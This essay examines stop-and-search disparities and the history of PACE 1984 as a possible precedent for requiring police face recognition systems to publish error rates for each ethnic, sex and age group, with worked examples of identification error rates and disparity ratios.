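# Stop-and-search disparities and PACE as a precedent for auditing error rates in police AI

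## Stop powers, police AI and the question of precedent

Stop and search is a police power to briefly detain and search a person without arresting them. In England and Wales its main legal basis is the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984, or PACE, which Parliament passed after two official inquiries examined police stops in 1981. The Act set a national test for when an officer may search and required officers to record their searches. Once forces also began to record ethnicity, researchers could compare search rates across ethnic groups, and the gaps have been in dispute ever since.

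Police forces now also use software to pick people out, most visibly through face recognition. POST, Parliament's science and technology office, reports that police cameras scanned 4.6 million faces in England and Wales during 2024, and that forces ran 252,798 searches of stored photographs. Some of these systems make mistakes more often for some groups than for others. Subgroup reporting would mean publishing results separately for each ethnic group, sex and age band, and for combinations such as Black women.

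One argument for compulsory subgroup reporting on police AI is that a disparity in police stops came to light only through later review. The history is more complicated. The Royal Commission on Criminal Procedure reported in January 1981, before the Brixton disorder and Lord Scarman's inquiry into it, and it recorded allegations and risks of discriminatory searching without a measured disparity to support them.

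Parliament may soon have to take a view. On 4 November 2026 the government announced in the Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026) that police technologies must be independently tested for bias by age, gender and race, and that a new watchdog will be able to seek court injunctions against forces that break the rules. The Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics, facial recognition* (2026), its response to a public consultation, commits the government to putting the framework into statute. A government can require that a system be tested for bias without requiring that its errors in use be published for each group.

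### The stop power and reasonable suspicion

The College of Policing (2016), the professional body that writes national guidance for forces, explains that most stop-and-search powers depend on reasonable suspicion. Under section 1 of the *Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984*, a constable may search only with reasonable grounds for suspecting that the search will find stolen or prohibited articles, or one of a few other listed items. The same test governs searches for drugs under a separate Act.

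The Home Office's *Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 (PACE) – Code A* (2023), the code of practice on these powers, splits the test into two parts. The officer must genuinely suspect that they will find the object. The suspicion must also have an objective basis in facts, information or intelligence from which a reasonable person could reach the same conclusion. A hunch that the officer cannot explain to an outsider never qualifies. If questioning before the search dispels the suspicion, the officer may not search. The answers cannot supply grounds that were missing when the officer stopped the person.

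The suspicion concerns an object on a particular person and need not involve guilt. An officer may search a nine-year-old who seems to be carrying a knife, even though the child is below the age of criminal responsibility. Race, age, sex and other protected characteristics cannot support the suspicion, alone or combined with anything else, unless the police have a description of a suspect. A known previous conviction or a generalisation about which groups commit crime cannot support it either.

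This still leaves much to judgement. Two constables can watch the same nervous teenager and disagree about whether there are grounds for a search. *Turning a spotlight on stop and search*, a guide from the campaign group StopWatch, calls the definition of reasonable suspicion "contested and controversial". Some powers don't require suspicion of the individual at all. Under section 60 of the Criminal Justice and Public Order Act 1994, a reasonable belief that serious violence may occur in an area is enough to authorise searches there. Code A warns officers that they may have to justify the overall pattern of their searches as well as each search, but a supervisor or court can examine that pattern only if somebody has kept records.

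### From an image to a police decision

In every police use of face recognition, the software finds a face in an image, converts its features into a numerical template and scores its similarity to stored templates. The operator sets a threshold, the score above which the system reports a possible match. According to POST, thresholds run from 0 to 1 and some live police systems use 0.6. The National Physical Laboratory, the UK's measurement institute, notes in its evaluation of one police system, *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025), that thresholds for different algorithms are not directly comparable.

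In retrospective face recognition, police investigating a case compare an image of an unknown person, called the probe image, with stored custody photographs. The probe image often comes from CCTV, a phone or a doorbell camera. The software returns a candidate list of stored photographs ranked by similarity. The length of the list depends on the maximum number of candidates and on the similarity threshold, if the force applies one. A trained operator then compares the faces by eye and passes any match to an investigating officer. The government factsheet *Police use of facial recognition* (2025) describes such a match as "one piece of intelligence" within a wider investigation. A national tool of this kind has existed since 2014.

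Live face recognition compares the faces of people passing a camera with a watchlist. A score above the threshold produces what the College of Policing's *Terminology* calls an alert. An operator assesses the alert, and an officer on the street decides whether to approach the person. The officer must form their own reasonable grounds for any arrest, since the alert alone does not justify one. The system deletes the data of anyone it does not match. The factsheet counted thirteen forces using live face recognition in England and Wales, while a Home Office paper published the same day, *Consultation on a new legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2025), counted ten.

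With operator-initiated face recognition, an officer photographs someone, usually with a phone, and searches for a match on the spot. According to Liberty Investigates' *Police expand use of facial recognition apps*, officers typically use it when a person refuses to give a name or seems to have given a false one. Forces say it also helps to identify people who are unconscious. By March 2026, South Wales and Gwent police were using it and the Metropolitan Police was trialling it.

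Who a false match affects depends on how police use facial recognition. With live cameras, an officer may stop a passer-by. In a retrospective search, someone whose custody photograph resembles the probe image may become a suspect in a crime they know nothing about. The National Physical Laboratory points out that the person in the probe image is not disadvantaged by the false match. On the street, a wrong result from the phone app can link the person in front of the officer to a stranger's record.

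The same debates also cover two other kinds of police software. A risk score estimates how likely a named person is to do something in future, such as reoffend within two years. A crime-prediction map estimates where crime is likely to occur and marks areas for extra patrols. Both usually learn from past police records, and their errors are harder to define than those of face recognition, where a match is either right or wrong when it is made. A high risk score looks wrong if the person is not recorded as reoffending, but that record depends partly on how closely police were watching. A map gives no information about any individual. Neither tool fits easily with Code A, which requires information about the person or their behaviour and rules out a previous conviction as a reason to search. Face recognition is therefore the easier test for a reporting duty, and a duty based on its error rates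 would need different measures for scores and maps.

### Two error rates

The true positive identification rate is the share of searches for people in the database that return the right person. The false positive identification rate is the share of searches for people not in the database that still return a possible match.

Suppose a force runs 1,000 retrospective searches, and the person in the probe image has a custody photograph on file in 600 of them but not in the other 400. The software returns the right person in 570 of the 600, a true positive identification rate of 95%. It also returns somebody in 12 of the 400, always wrongly, so the false positive identification rate is 3%.

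The chance that a given match is wrong differs from both figures. If the remaining 30 searches returned nobody, the force has 582 matches, and 12 of them, about 2%, are wrong. If only 100 of the people searched for were on file and 900 were not, the same software at the same threshold would return 95 right matches and 27 wrong ones, which is more than a fifth of all matches. A law that only required forces to publish "the error rate" would let them choose among very different numbers.

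Lowering the threshold means a force misses fewer suspects but gets more false matches. In the National Physical Laboratory's test, lowering it from 0.9 to 0.7 raised the true positive identification rate from 91.9% to 99.8%, and the false positive identification rate from zero to 32.6%. Any published rate therefore needs to be reported with its threshold.

For live systems, the College of Policing's *Key performance metrics* (2022) divides false alerts by the number of people who walk past the camera, and advises that the result should be 0.1% or less in most settings. On a street with 20,000 passers-by, that limit allows up to 20 false alerts. Misses are harder to count because a force does not know which wanted people walked by unnoticed. The College's method is to put known people, such as police staff, on a special watchlist, have them walk past the cameras, and measure how often the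 system picks them out. To report misses by subgroup, a force would need enough volunteers from every group to produce a meaningful figure, which is much harder than publishing a log of alerts.

### Selection, error and discrimination

People who argue about bias in policing often confuse three claims. A selection disparity exists when police stop, search or flag one group at a higher rate than another. It is usually measured by the disparity ratio, which is one group's rate divided by the other's. An error disparity exists when police wrongly select members of one group at a higher rate than members of another. Unlawful discrimination is a legal conclusion about how a public body treated people, and neither disparity establishes it alone.

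Disparity ratios and error rates can vary independently. Suppose 10,000 people from each of two groups walk past a live camera. The watchlist includes 40 people from the first group and 10 from the second, and the software flags exactly those 50. The disparity ratio is 4, but the software has made no errors. The gap comes from the watchlist, the choice of street or the offences that police pursue. Now suppose the list includes 30 people from each group and the software flags all of them, but also raises 8 false alerts in the first group and 2 in the second. The disparity ratio falls to about 1.2, which might go unremarked, yet people in the first group who are not on the list face four times the risk of a false alert.

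Published findings do not always make clear whether they describe an error disparity or a selection disparity. Wilding and Booth's *Essex police pauses facial recognition camera use after study finds racial bias* reported that the force suspended its live cameras after academics found that Black people were "significantly more likely" to be identified than members of other ethnic groups. More identifications could mean more false alerts or better detection of people who were on the list, and these problems need different remedies. The National Physical Laboratory measured an error disparity in the software that searches the Police National Database, but it also calculated that the mix of people whom police search for can affect the fairness of the results more than the algorithm's bias does. Even accurate software will produce a selection disparity if police use it mostly on one group.

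A stop and search that finds nothing was not necessarily a mistake, because a reasonable suspicion can turn out to be false. The find rate, the share of searches that turn up what the officer was looking for, is therefore an indirect sign of how good the grounds were. Researchers have to infer error rates from it, whereas a face recognition test can measure them directly.

Rates alone cannot establish whether discrimination is unlawful. Broadly, the Equality Act 2010 forbids treating a person less favourably because of a characteristic such as race. It also forbids a general practice that puts one group at a particular disadvantage, unless the body can justify it. An officer who searches a man because he is Black has discriminated even if the force's overall figures show no disparity. A force with a wide disparity may have a lawful explanation for it. Technical standards of fairness use different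 criteria from the law. The National Physical Laboratory counts a system as equitable if the differences between groups are not statistically significant, or if they make no practical difference to the people concerned. A system can meet the first condition just because the test was too small to detect a gap.

### What an argument from precedent needs

Citing PACE as a precedent for face recognition law is an argument by analogy, because PACE does not bind anyone who legislates on the subject. The strength of the argument depends on a few conditions.

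PACE is a useful precedent for police AI only if the two problems share the feature that made PACE's remedy sensible. Requiring officers to record searches made sense if they had wide discretion that nobody could inspect afterwards. Police AI is also hard to inspect, at least in part. Liberty Investigates' *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* reported that nobody knows how many people police have questioned after a wrong match from the national database.

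Using PACE as a precedent also requires knowing why its recording requirement worked or failed, not only whether policing changed afterwards. If recording disappointed because officers left forms incomplete, software that logs every search automatically would avoid much of that problem. If it disappointed because forces published their disparities and nobody had to act on them, better logs would have the same weakness.

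Finally, there may be no difference between the cases that defeats the comparison. The most obvious difference is that a laboratory can test face recognition software on thousands of labelled photographs before any force uses it, whereas nobody could have tested a constable this way in 1981. Such testing might make routine reporting from the street unnecessary, but it might equally make a reporting duty cheaper and more exact than the one PACE imposed, which would strengthen the argument.

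The evidence on these conditions comes from the 1981 inquiries, decades of search records, and controlled tests of the software and the people who check its results. Formal analysis addresses how a model's errors differ from an officer's choices. Deployment logs, inspections and cases of wrongful identification show what happens when police use the software. The whole argument assumes that institutions behave differently once they have to report, and studies of compulsory recording and publication in other settings test that assumption.

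## What the 1981 inquiries found and what PACE enacted

The government appointed the Royal Commission on Criminal Procedure in February 1978, under Sir Cyril Philips, to review how police investigate crime and how cases reach trial. Only a few pages of its report cover stop and search. Lord Scarman, a senior judge, led a separate inquiry into the causes of three days of disorder in Brixton, south London, in April 1981, three months after the Commission had reported. Most of PACE's stop-and-search law came from the Commission, though people often describe the Act as the answer to Scarman.

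### Search powers before PACE

The Royal Commission on Criminal Procedure's *Report* (1981) counted more than twenty separate powers to stop and search people, for anything from protected birds' eggs to firearms. Parliament had granted them one at a time over more than a century. Their criteria differed, and only particular officers, such as ports police, could use some of them. Police could stop and search people for stolen goods in only some parts of the country. In London, section 66 of the Metropolitan Police Act 1839 let a constable search anyone who "may be reasonably suspected of having or conveying" stolen property. Most of the powers required some form of reasonable suspicion, though the Commission thought police might in practice treat this as a lower standard than the one for an arrest.

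Police search powers had odd gaps as well as overlaps. In *Part I of the Written Evidence* (1978), the Metropolitan Police Commissioner pointed out that a constable could search someone suspected of an offence against badgers, but could search someone suspected of carrying an offensive weapon only after arresting them. His officers searched football supporters anyway and hoped for their consent. Civil actions against him and his officers over arrests, searches and similar matters had risen from 16 in 1967 to 73 in 1977, and he expected people to become harder to bluff. He asked for a nationwide version of section 66 that also covered articles meant to cause injury or damage. He also wanted officers to be able to search people because of where they were, if a search might help to prevent a serious crime.

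Other witnesses told the Commission that the existing powers were too wide. They alleged that police stopped particular groups at random, picked people for drug searches by their hair or clothes, and used road traffic law to stop vehicles "merely because the driver is young or black". The Commission did not test or uphold these allegations in its discussion of stop and search. Few witnesses wanted to abolish the powers. Most complained that nobody controlled how officers used them and that people had no effective remedy after an unlawful search.

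### The Royal Commission's proposals

The Commission wanted one power for all of England and Wales. It would let officers search anyone in a public place if they had reasonable grounds to suspect that the person was carrying stolen goods or anything illegal to have in public, such as drugs, firearms or housebreaking tools. The main change was that officers could search for offensive weapons. The Commission also considered a simpler scheme in which officers could search only people they had already arrested. Supporters expected this to make officers think harder before searching someone. The Commission rejected it because officers might arrest more people, and an arrest restricts liberty more than a search does.

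The Commission said every search had to rest on reasonable suspicion, and it did not adopt the Metropolitan Commissioner's idea of searching people because of where they were. A few paragraphs later, though, it wrote that the power should be available when police believed from experience that a group of football supporters, or a gang of youths at a seaside town, was likely to commit offences, for example because one or more of them might have weapons. It is hard to see how that belief gives an officer grounds to suspect any particular member.

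The power to search for offensive weapons divided the Commission. Some members argued that almost anything can count as an offensive weapon if its owner intends to use it as one, so officers would have very little basis for deciding whom to search. They saw a risk of "random and discriminatory searches" that could worsen relations between the police and young people, "particularly black youth". The majority replied that the reasonable suspicion test and new safeguards should reduce the risk. They thought that if the offence was defined too vaguely, Parliament should fix the definition and still let the police search.

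The Commission called a stricter application of reasonable suspicion the principal safeguard, but it acknowledged complaints that police interpreted the test loosely and that courts did not routinely examine it. It considered listing acceptable grounds in a statute or a code of practice but concluded, like two earlier committees, that street encounters vary too much for such a list to be workable.

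It proposed a system of records instead. Before a search, the officer would tell the person the reason for it and write that reason in a notebook, and the person could ask for a copy. An informal conversation in the street would need no record. Supervising officers would have a specific duty to collect and scrutinise figures on searches and their results, and to watch for signs that officers were searching at random, arbitrarily or in a discriminatory way. Government inspectors would review the matter on their annual visit to each force. The chief constable's annual report would give the number of stops and searches, so that the local police authority could see how widely officers used the power.

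A search without a stated reason would be unlawful. The Commission did not want courts to exclude evidence from unlawful searches, because it thought this rule had not controlled police searches particularly well in the United States. It relied instead on civil claims and police discipline.

This design has a weakness that bears directly on the use of PACE as a precedent. Supervisors had to look for discriminatory searching, but the Commission specified records of reasons, results and totals, not of ethnicity. From those records a supervisor could notice that one constable found far less than her colleagues, or that another wrote the same stock phrase every time, but could not calculate a disparity ratio.

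### The "sus" law and Operation Swamp 81

Figures by ethnicity did exist for a different police practice, the use of "sus". This was the popular name for the offence, under section 4 of the Vagrancy Act 1824, of loitering as a suspected person with intent to commit an arrestable offence. The barrister Leslie Thomas (2022) explains in *The Brixton Riots* that the prosecution had to prove two suspicious acts, one that made the accused a "suspected person" and a second that amounted to loitering with intent. The acts could be of the same kind, with no minimum interval between them. Magistrates tried these cases without a jury, often on the word of the arresting officers.

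The Commission for Racial Equality, a public body, gave a parliamentary committee figures on arrests for sus in the Metropolitan Police District. Black people made up 44% of those arrested in 1977 and 1978 and 40% in 1979, far above their share of the population. The committee recommended repeal in 1980, MPs of both main parties supported it, and it took effect on 27 August 1981. Parliament had therefore seen figures showing a disparity in policing before either inquiry reported, but they covered arrests for only one offence, and nobody could work out from them how often officers searched people in the street.

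Operation Swamp 81 began in Brixton on 6 April 1981, while sus was still in force. The Metropolitan Police sent extra officers into selected streets to catch robbers by stopping large numbers of people. Between 6 and 11 April, officers made 943 stops, more than half of them of Black people. The stops led to 118 arrests, about one for every eight stops, and 75 charges. These are Scarman's figures, as given in a bulletin by State Research, a group of investigators who were very critical of his report. The bulletin gives no figures by age and no arrest figures by ethnicity. *Stop and Search Powers in England & Wales* (James and Hester, 2022) gives looser totals of over 1,000 searches and 150 arrests over ten days, by 150 plainclothes officers. State Research's numbers are better to use because they come from a summary of the inquiry's own report.

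Thomas and James and Hester all write that the operation relied on sus. So does The National Archives' *The Brixton riots and the Scarman Report*, which describes sus as a power to stop and search on suspicion. This confuses an offence with a search power. Hansard's *Police and Criminal Evidence Bill*, part of Parliament's official record, shows that William Whitelaw, the Home Secretary, drew the distinction when he presented the government's Bill to MPs in 1982. He told them that sus "was an offence by itself", whereas the Bill created no new offences and only let police check whether someone had an unlawful article on them.

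An officer who arrested somebody for sus could search them afterwards, but this cannot explain most of Swamp's stops. The operation led to 118 arrests from 943 stops, so at least 825 stops ended without an arrest. If officers searched those people, they needed another power or the person's consent. For an operation against robbery in London, the most likely powers were section 66 of the 1839 Act and the separate power to search for drugs, although this is an inference from the law in force at the time. Officers may still have used sus for some of the arrests. The repeal of sus in August 1981 did not change the powers to stop and search.

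### Lord Scarman's report

Two days after the disorder ended, Whitelaw asked Scarman to "inquire urgently into the serious disorder in Brixton" of 10 to 12 April and to report, with power to make recommendations. Scarman published his report on 25 November 1981. He described the riots as essentially "an outburst of anger and resentment by young black people against the police", in a passage quoted in Time's *Racial Wounds*. He saw unemployment, bad housing and what he called racial disadvantage behind the anger. *Scarman—judicial oversight*, a socialist article that found the report far too mild, notes that he called Swamp "a serious mistake".

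Scarman wrote that the direction and policies of the Metropolitan Police were not racist, but that "racial prejudice does manifest itself occasionally in the behaviour of a few officers". He also wrote that institutional racism did not exist in Britain, though he accepted that racial disadvantage and discrimination did. State Research objected that witnesses had documented many cases of racial harassment by police, and that Scarman had reduced these to the conduct of a few individuals.

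In 1999 a second judge, Sir William Macpherson, came to the opposite conclusion. After examining the police investigation into the murder of Stephen Lawrence, a Black teenager, he found institutional racism in the Metropolitan Police and elsewhere. The two judges differed partly because they were looking for different things. Macpherson's definition, which James and Hester quote, covers "unwitting prejudice, ignorance, thoughtlessness and racist stereotyping" in an organisation's processes. Scarman's finding was about direction and policies, and doesn't address most of this.

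Scarman considered stop and search necessary against street crime and agreed with the Commission's proposed safeguards. In July 1982 a minister confirmed this to Parliament and announced that the government accepted both the powers and the safeguards (Hansard, 1982). James and Hester credit Scarman with recommending that national legislation replace the sus laws, but the dates make that hard to accept as an account of PACE's origins. The Commission had proposed the national search power ten months before Scarman reported, and Parliament had already abolished sus by then.

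Scarman influenced other parts of the legislation. The Bill gave legal force to his proposal that police should consult local communities. He also wanted racially prejudiced behaviour to become a specific offence in the police discipline code, and MPs were still arguing about this in October 1984. Statewatch's *Racial discrimination by police to be an offence* (1991), an index entry for press reports of the time, mentions that Conservative backbenchers warned of a "major backbench revolt" if the government accepted the change. According to Hansard (1984), a minister defended the change to the Commons as Scarman's recommendation and denied that it would harm the police.

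### From proposals to statute

The government began consulting on the Commission's report in August 1981, and the Commons debated it on 20 November, five days before Scarman published his report. Whitelaw introduced a Bill in late 1982 and told MPs that its first part closely followed the Commission on stop and search. The Bill lapsed at the 1983 general election, and Parliament passed a revised version the next year.

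Section 1 of the *Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984* created the national power to search people and vehicles in public places for stolen goods, offensive weapons and tools for burglary or theft. Section 2 requires officers, before they search, to give their name and station, the object of the search and their grounds for it, and to tell the person about the right to a copy of the record. The 1982 Bill would have made officers explain their grounds only to people who asked. A search without the steps in section 2 is unlawful, and the person may lawfully resist it, as a minister explained in Hansard's *Power of constable to stop and search*.

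Section 3 dealt with the record. The *Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984*, in the version that was in force in February 1991, required the officer to write it on the spot or as soon as practicable afterwards, unless making a record was not practicable at all. It had to state:

- the object of the search and the grounds for it
- the date, time and place
- whether the officer found anything, and what
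- any injury or damage that appeared to result
- which constable carried out the search
- the person's name, if the officer knew it, or otherwise a description

An officer could not detain anyone just to find out their name. Anyone searched had twelve months to ask for a copy of the search record. Under section 5, the chief officer's annual report had to give monthly totals of searches for stolen goods, offensive weapons and other prohibited articles, and of the arrests that followed. The report could not include details of individual searches.

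The code of practice on stop and search was added late. The Commission had doubted that a code could define reasonable suspicion, and Whitelaw's first draft codes covered only the treatment, questioning and identification of suspects. MPs pressed for a stop-and-search code in May 1984. The government agreed that October, when a minister told the Commons that the police themselves wanted one (Hansard, 1984). The Home Office's *Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 (S.66) Codes of Practice* (1985) contained four codes, including the first version of what is now Code A, on stop and search.

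| | Commission's position in 1981 | What Parliament did |
|---|---|---|
| Search power | One national power to replace all the others | Section 1 created a national power, but older ones, such as the drugs power, continued beside it |
| List of grounds for suspicion | Impracticable | No list in section 1; a code of practice followed in 1985 |
| Reason for the search | Officer must give it, or the search is unlawful | Enacted in section 2 |
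| Written record | In the officer's notebook, with a copy on request | Enacted in section 3, with more detail |
| Supervisors' scrutiny | A specific duty to look for discriminatory searching | Left out of Part I of the Act |
| Annual inspection | Inspectors to examine searches in each force | Left out of Part I of the Act |
| Published totals | Numbers in the chief constable's annual report | Enacted in section 5, with resulting arrests |
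| Ethnicity of the person | Not proposed | Not required |

Whitelaw applied the safeguards to the older search powers as well as the new one. The Commission had expected supervisors and inspectors to look for patterns in the search records. Parliament required the records, but the part of the Act on stop and search gave neither group a duty to examine them for patterns.

### Ethnicity in the first search records

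PACE did not originally require officers to record the ethnicity of the people they searched, and it set no ethnic categories. Officers had to record a person's name or, if they did not know it, a written description, which might well mention skin colour. According to a minister's answer in Hansard (1997), the requirement to record ethnic appearance began on 1 April 1993, seven years after the stop-and-search powers came into use.

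The omission is striking because ethnic monitoring was already familiar. According to Statewatch's *UK* (1998), most local authorities set up such systems in the late 1970s and early 1980s, and campaigners argued that police should do the same, but forces were reluctant. Hansard records that in the Commons debate on Scarman's report in December 1981, Whitelaw accepted ethnic monitoring for the Civil Service, arguing that the government could remedy racial disadvantage "only if the relevant information is available". He did not apply this reasoning to police searches in the Bill he presented a year later.

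In Parliament's May 1984 debate, an MP cited Home Office research that analysed recorded stops at the Kensington, Peckham, Watford and Luton police stations by the ethnic origin of the people stopped (Hansard, 1984). A study of four stations could not describe the whole country, but it shows that stops could be counted by ethnic origin before PACE became law.

The history better supports the claim that Parliament created a general duty to record searches and then had to add the information needed to look for discrimination. Read this way, PACE supports writing a reporting law for police AI that covers subgroups from the start. The history does not support the version of the argument from precedent in which Parliament saw a disparity in searches and responded with a duty to publish figures for each ethnic group.

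### Objections to the new power and the replies

Critics at the time mostly worried about the power itself. Hillyard (1981), in *From Belfast to Britain*, argued that the Commission had been very vague in defining its new powers to search on reasonable suspicion and, with a senior officer's authority, to set up road checks. Drawing on Northern Ireland, he warned that wider powers expose more people to intrusive policing and so reduce public support for the police.

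Jones (1981), in *Police Powers and Police Accountability*, accepted some of these worries but thought the critics had overlooked a chance for reform. Jones argued that clearer rules could help the police and protect the public, and that Parliament could easily remedy the excesses. Jones opposed the special powers, such as long detention, that the Commission wanted for "grave offences", but denied that the police would merely be supervising themselves, since the proposals combined internal and external review.

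That reply fits the Commission's scheme better than the Act. The searched person's copy of the record and the published totals did give information to people outside the force. But Part I of the Act did not mention the inspectors, who would have been the most expert outside readers. A police authority could see from the totals if searches had doubled, but not who was being searched.

Hillyard was right that the reform widened police power. In October 1984 a minister recommended the Bill to MPs because it gave police "more powers to stop and search", and boasted that the government had resisted repeated efforts to cut them. The effect varied by area. London's officers could already search for stolen goods under the 1839 Act, so the main new power for them was to search for weapons. In areas with no such local power, officers also gained the power to search for stolen goods.

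Several MPs and peers raised the same concerns as the Commission's minority. One MP asked Whitelaw whether a bunch of keys in someone's pocket could justify a search, since courts had treated keys as an offensive weapon. Whitelaw told him to read the clause. Another, Robert Kilroy-Silk, said such powers had caused great ill-feeling and proved ineffective, and asked for evidence that they would reduce crime. Whitelaw appealed to authority instead, answering that Scarman believed they would, and that Scarman and the Commission gave the powers "a very good parentage".

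The government did have some evidence from Scotland, where police had recently gained a power to search for weapons. Hansard (1982) reports a minister's figure of about 750 people searched in the first ten months, just over a third of whom had an offensive weapon. This find rate suggests that officers often had good grounds, though nearly two-thirds of the people searched had no weapon. It doesn't show whether crime fell, which needs a separate measurement, although Baroness Trumpington, who had raised the subject, thought results of this kind proved that it must have.

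One member of the Commission had wanted only uniformed officers to search people, and in June 1984 Lord Elwyn-Jones proposed the same limit in the Lords. Critics feared that people would mistake plain-clothes officers for muggers. Ministers replied that these officers already used search powers without this kind of trouble, and that having to identify themselves would resolve any isolated misunderstanding. That reply looks too confident, since Swamp had used plain-clothes officers only three years earlier. In October 1984, the Commons rejected a Lords amendment restricting stop and search.

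The Opposition's spokesman made a more general criticism of the idea of balance, on which the Commission had built its report. In the November 1981 debate, recorded in Hansard's *Criminal Procedure (Philips Report)* (1981), he called the concept so universal "as to be meaningless". He argued that everyone wants a balance between liberty and effective policing but people disagree about where to strike it. The same objection applies to the safeguards, because nobody could judge whether they offset the wider power without measuring how officers used it and on whom.

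### What an inquiry can establish

An inquiry is good at reconstructing decisions. The catalogue of the University of London Library's *Scarman Inquiry into the Brixton Riots* lists transcripts for 26 days of public hearings in the summer of 1981. Constables, senior officers, a shopkeeper, youth workers, clergy and Brixton residents gave evidence. Commander Brian Fairbairn, whose police district included Brixton, answered questions over several days about the Swamp operation and stop-and-search tactics. Statewatch's *`Swamp 81' criticism justified say police* (1991) reports that he later accepted the inquiry report's criticism of his decision to order the operation. Search records alone would not have shown who ordered Swamp or what they hoped to achieve. An inquiry into live face recognition could ask similar questions about who chose the street, the watchlist and the threshold.

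The evidence available to Scarman's inquiry depended on who agreed to speak. The National Archives notes that the Brixton Defence Campaign, which supported people arrested in the disorder, boycotted the hearings along with many other community groups. They expected a whitewash and feared that prosecutors would use their evidence against Black defendants. Some people with direct experience of the policing Scarman was examining therefore stayed away, and he could not know how much their accounts would have differed from those he heard.

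The causes of the disorder are even harder to establish. Scarman had good reason to think that Swamp inflamed feeling in Brixton, since the disorder began during the operation and witnesses described their anger about it, but he could not test whether the disorder would have happened without it. Disorder also broke out in more than thirty other towns and cities that year, so one operation in Brixton cannot explain all the unrest, although it may have set off the first outbreak.

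The finding that more than half of Swamp's stops were of Black people also did not establish a disparity ratio, because calculating one requires a count of the people officers could have stopped. Suppose exactly half of the stops were of Black people. If Black people also made up half of those on the streets that week, the ratio of their stop rate to everyone else's would be 1. If they made up a quarter, it would be 3. Scarman could learn from residents' evidence how the operation felt to the people it targeted, but not which ratio was closer to the truth.

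## What stop-and-search records show about disparity

### How ethnicity entered the record

Parliament first legislated for race statistics in criminal justice in section 95 of the Criminal Justice Act 1991, seven years after PACE. The section requires the Home Secretary to publish information each year to help people who work in criminal justice avoid discriminating on the grounds of race or sex, or on any other improper ground. The Home Secretary decides what information to publish, and the section did not require constables to record anything new.

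From April 1993, administrative rules required officers to record the ethnic appearance of people they searched. From April 1996, the rules also required every force to monitor arrests and cautions by ethnicity. Officers judged ethnicity by eye, using four categories: White, Black, Asian and other. By the end of the 1990s, the recorded national search rate for Black people was about five times the rate for White people.

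Macpherson's 1999 report on the Stephen Lawrence case recommended much fuller records. Officers would record every stop, whether or not a search followed and whatever law they used, along with the reason, the outcome and the person's own description of their ethnicity. Forces and police authorities would analyse the records, inspectors would review them, and the results would be public. This was close to the Royal Commission's 1981 scheme, but it added ethnicity, which that scheme had left out.

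The government adopted most of it. From April 2003, a revised Code A required officers to ask people to define their own ethnicity, using categories from the 2001 Census. By April 2005, forces also had to record "stop and account", in which an officer asks someone to explain what they are doing without searching them. The government dropped that national requirement in March 2011.

Section 3 of PACE itself did not require officers to record ethnicity until that same month, more than 26 years after Parliament passed the Act. An amendment made by the Crime and Security Act 2010 requires the search record to state the person's ethnic origins as they describe them, and the officer's own perception if it differs. This information is needed to calculate a disparity ratio. The amendment also shortened the record, removing officers' statutory duty to write down whether they found anything, which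 is needed to calculate a find rate. The Home Office still collects outcomes through the annual data return it requires from forces, but a future Home Secretary could drop them from the return without asking Parliament.

### Search rates and disparity ratios

Police in England and Wales carried out 528,582 searches in the year to March 2025, according to the Home Office's *Police powers and procedures* (2025). That is about nine per 1,000 residents and 65% below the peak of 1.52 million in the year to March 2009. The Home Office's *Stop and search, arrests, and mental health detentions, March 2026* (2026), published on 1 October, extends the series by a year.

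In the year to March 2025, officers searched Black people at 3.8 times the rate for White people, based on self-defined ethnicity, slightly up on the year before. But 18% of records contained no self-defined ethnicity. When the Home Office filled those gaps with the ethnicity recorded by the officer, the ratio was 4.9, slightly down from 5.0. Whether the disparity appears to be growing or shrinking therefore depends on how the missing answers are handled.

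A ratio also doesn't show how often police search each group. The government's ethnicity statistics for the year to March 2023 recorded 24.5 searches per 1,000 Black people and 5.9 per 1,000 White people. If police halved their searches of both groups, the ratio would stay the same, but they would search thousands fewer Black people.

*Investigating Disproportionality in Stop and Search in London* (Dawson, DuGuay and colleagues, 2026), a study by the Mayor's Office for Policing and Crime, puts the ratio of Black to White search rates in London at 3.82 for 2023. Its results imply about 50,000 searches of Black Londoners and 52,000 of White Londoners, although the 2021 Census counted about four times as many White residents (4.73 million) as Black residents (1.19 million). Dividing searches by residents gives 42 searches per 1,000 Black residents and 11 per 1,000 White residents, a ratio of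 3.8.

The longer-term trend is harder to read because the population figures changed. The national ratio was about 9 for the year to March 2020, much higher than in 2025, but it was calculated using populations from the 2011 Census. The 2021 Census counted 29% more Black residents and only 1% more White residents, so switching to it would cut a ratio of 9 to about 7 even if policing stayed the same. In London, Dawson and colleagues describe the disparity over the past decade as relatively stable. The Mayor of London's *Largest-ever research project on police use of Stop and Search* (2026) gives a ratio of 3.4 as of February 2026, and 5.3 for weapons searches.

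Age and sex matter at least as much as ethnicity. Men aged 18 to 34 make up 10.8% of the population but 45.4% of the people searched whose age and sex were recorded, so they are searched at almost seven times the rate of everyone else. Few people would call that proof of discrimination, since young men also commit more of the offences that police search for.

Age also complicates the ethnic comparison. The Black population is younger than the White population, so some of the overall ratio must reflect age. In a minister's answer of 18 May 2026, reproduced by Parallel Parliament's *Stop and Search* (2026), the ratio for Black children was 2.7, compared with 3.8 for people of all ages. Readers can see this difference only if a force publishes figures for each combination of ethnicity and age, rather than separate tables.

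### Residents and people on the street

All these ratios divide searches by the number of residents. Police can only search the people they meet, and the people on a street at eleven at night may look nothing like those who live there. Differences between London boroughs suggest that this matters a good deal. Dawson and colleagues give the following figures for the year to February 2025, in which a positive outcome means anything other than no further action:

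| Area | Searches | Black to White ratio | Positive outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kensington and Chelsea | 2,775 | 15.0 | 34.2% |
| Richmond upon Thames | 748 | 9.3 | 31.8% |
| Westminster | 9,593 | 8.7 | 33.7% |
| Newham | 5,436 | 1.3 | 33.6% |
| Barking and Dagenham | 2,854 | 1.0 | 37.0% |
| All London | 117,339 | 3.7 | 33.9% |

Differences in officers' prejudice are unlikely to fully explain why the disparity is fifteen times as high in Kensington and Chelsea as in Barking. Kensington and Chelsea has a fairly small Black population and hosts the Notting Hill Carnival, which draws huge crowds and a large police operation every August. The numerator of the search rate includes searches of visitors, but the denominator includes only residents. Westminster, which includes the West End, has a similar problem all year.

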